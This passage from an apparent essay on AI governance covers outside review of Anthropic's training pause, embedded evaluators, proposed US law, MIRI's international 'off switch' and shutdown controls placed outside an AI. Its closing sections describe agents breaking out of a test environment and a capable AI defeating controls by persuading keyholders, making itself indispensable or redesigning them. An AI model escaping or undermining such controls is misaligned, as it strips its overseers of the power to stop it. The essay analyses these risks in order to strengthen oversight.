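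Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date or will see the new one, and that Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to resume training. The writer does believe that the company moved something, because it had already disclosed a delay to investors in its October prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk. The criticism is fair even if Anthropic is honest, since an outsider can't tell whether a pause ended because the model is safe or because a competitor is catching up. The caretaker's officials would have the same problem if the caretaker judged its own release.

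Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with employee-like access, could be part of the answer. Amodei proposed them in September, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed his proposal the same day, according to Perez. UNN reports that Anthropic agreed in October to have METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, evaluate its models and safety practices. Evaluators can tell whether a company is keeping its promises, but they need someone with authority to act on what they find.

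Amodei's proposals for a US law would supply some of that authority. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) says they include compulsory testing by government agencies or licensed organisations, and a regulator that could ban the release of a model it found too dangerous. Hours after his essay appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become. Both ideas would move the decision away from the developers. A ban on release would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally, so Amodei also wants companies to assess the risks before each round of training and before internal use.

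### An international off switch

MIRI wants governments to build the means of stopping AI before they agree on whether to use it. The *Summary* of its research agenda describes an "off switch" made up of technical systems, laws and institutions that would let humanity shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere and check that none had restarted. Governments would monitor and restrict the advanced chips AI requires, limit the publication of certain research, and steer key researchers towards safer work.

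MIRI argues that countries could start on this without all believing that a halt is necessary, since it seems uncontroversial that people should be *able* to stop a potentially catastrophic technology. That may be too optimistic, because a government that expected to win the race might see the switch as a weapon for its rivals and have reason to object long before anyone proposed using it. Still, the alternatives also involve countries stopping one another. In one that MIRI describes, states threaten to sabotage rival projects by launching cyberattacks or destroying data centres. Such threats could hold back AI for a while but could also start a war.

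Any of these arrangements puts fewer people in charge of AI, and MIRI acknowledges that this could help an authoritarian government entrench itself. It considers the risk more severe if one country imposes the halt after winning a decisive lead, and relatively low if many countries build the switch together. This is plausible for the same reason that five independent keys are safer than one, but only if the countries remain independent once the system is in place, when the strongest members will have the best access to its inspectors and records.

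The off switch would do much of the caretaker's job by blocking dangerous AI projects, without putting an AI in charge. If governments also wanted a caretaker, they could use the same switch to stop it, since it would run on the same kind of chips. They would need to build the switch before the caretaker. MIRI considers chip controls promising because only a few suppliers can make the chips, and expects the controls to become much less promising if the supply chain expands. A caretaker in charge of the chip trade could expand that supply chain.

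### Controls outside the AI

Even a well-chosen group of keyholders needs a switch that works when the AI doesn't cooperate. Perez argues that instructions and training can't guarantee this, and that shutdown has to depend on controls the AI cannot alter, disable or bypass.

An AI model is separate from the program that runs it. To send an email, the model only produces a request, and an ordinary program with access to the email account carries it out. People can stop the email, whatever the model outputs, by cancelling the program's password, closing the account or cutting the connection. People could similarly control the access codes to a caretaker AI's robots, power stations and data centres. They could then take away its powers without needing its cooperation.

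Perez would have the law require such controls at every point where someone could halt an AI agent, so that one failure doesn't leave it running. He would let public authorities order a stop at the level of computing infrastructure in an emergency, and give regulators and independent evaluators a right to see the evidence they need to make that decision. He also wants backup channels and plans to contain the damage, because he expects some stops to fail.

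Controls outside an AI work only while the AI is unable to defeat them. The test environment that OpenAI's agents broke out of in July 2026 was one such control, and its designers had thought it would hold. A caretaker AI would be much more capable than those agents. It could also defeat outside controls without hacking anything, by persuading the people who held the access codes or by becoming so useful that nobody dared to shut it down.

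Outside controls are still better than relying on the caretaker's goodwill, because engineers can inspect a power line or a list of access codes but can't yet inspect an AI's goals. The governments would have to install the controls before switching the caretaker on, and test them regularly by disconnecting parts of the caretaker without warning. They would also have to stop it from repairing or redesigning the controls, even though it would probably be the best engineer they had.
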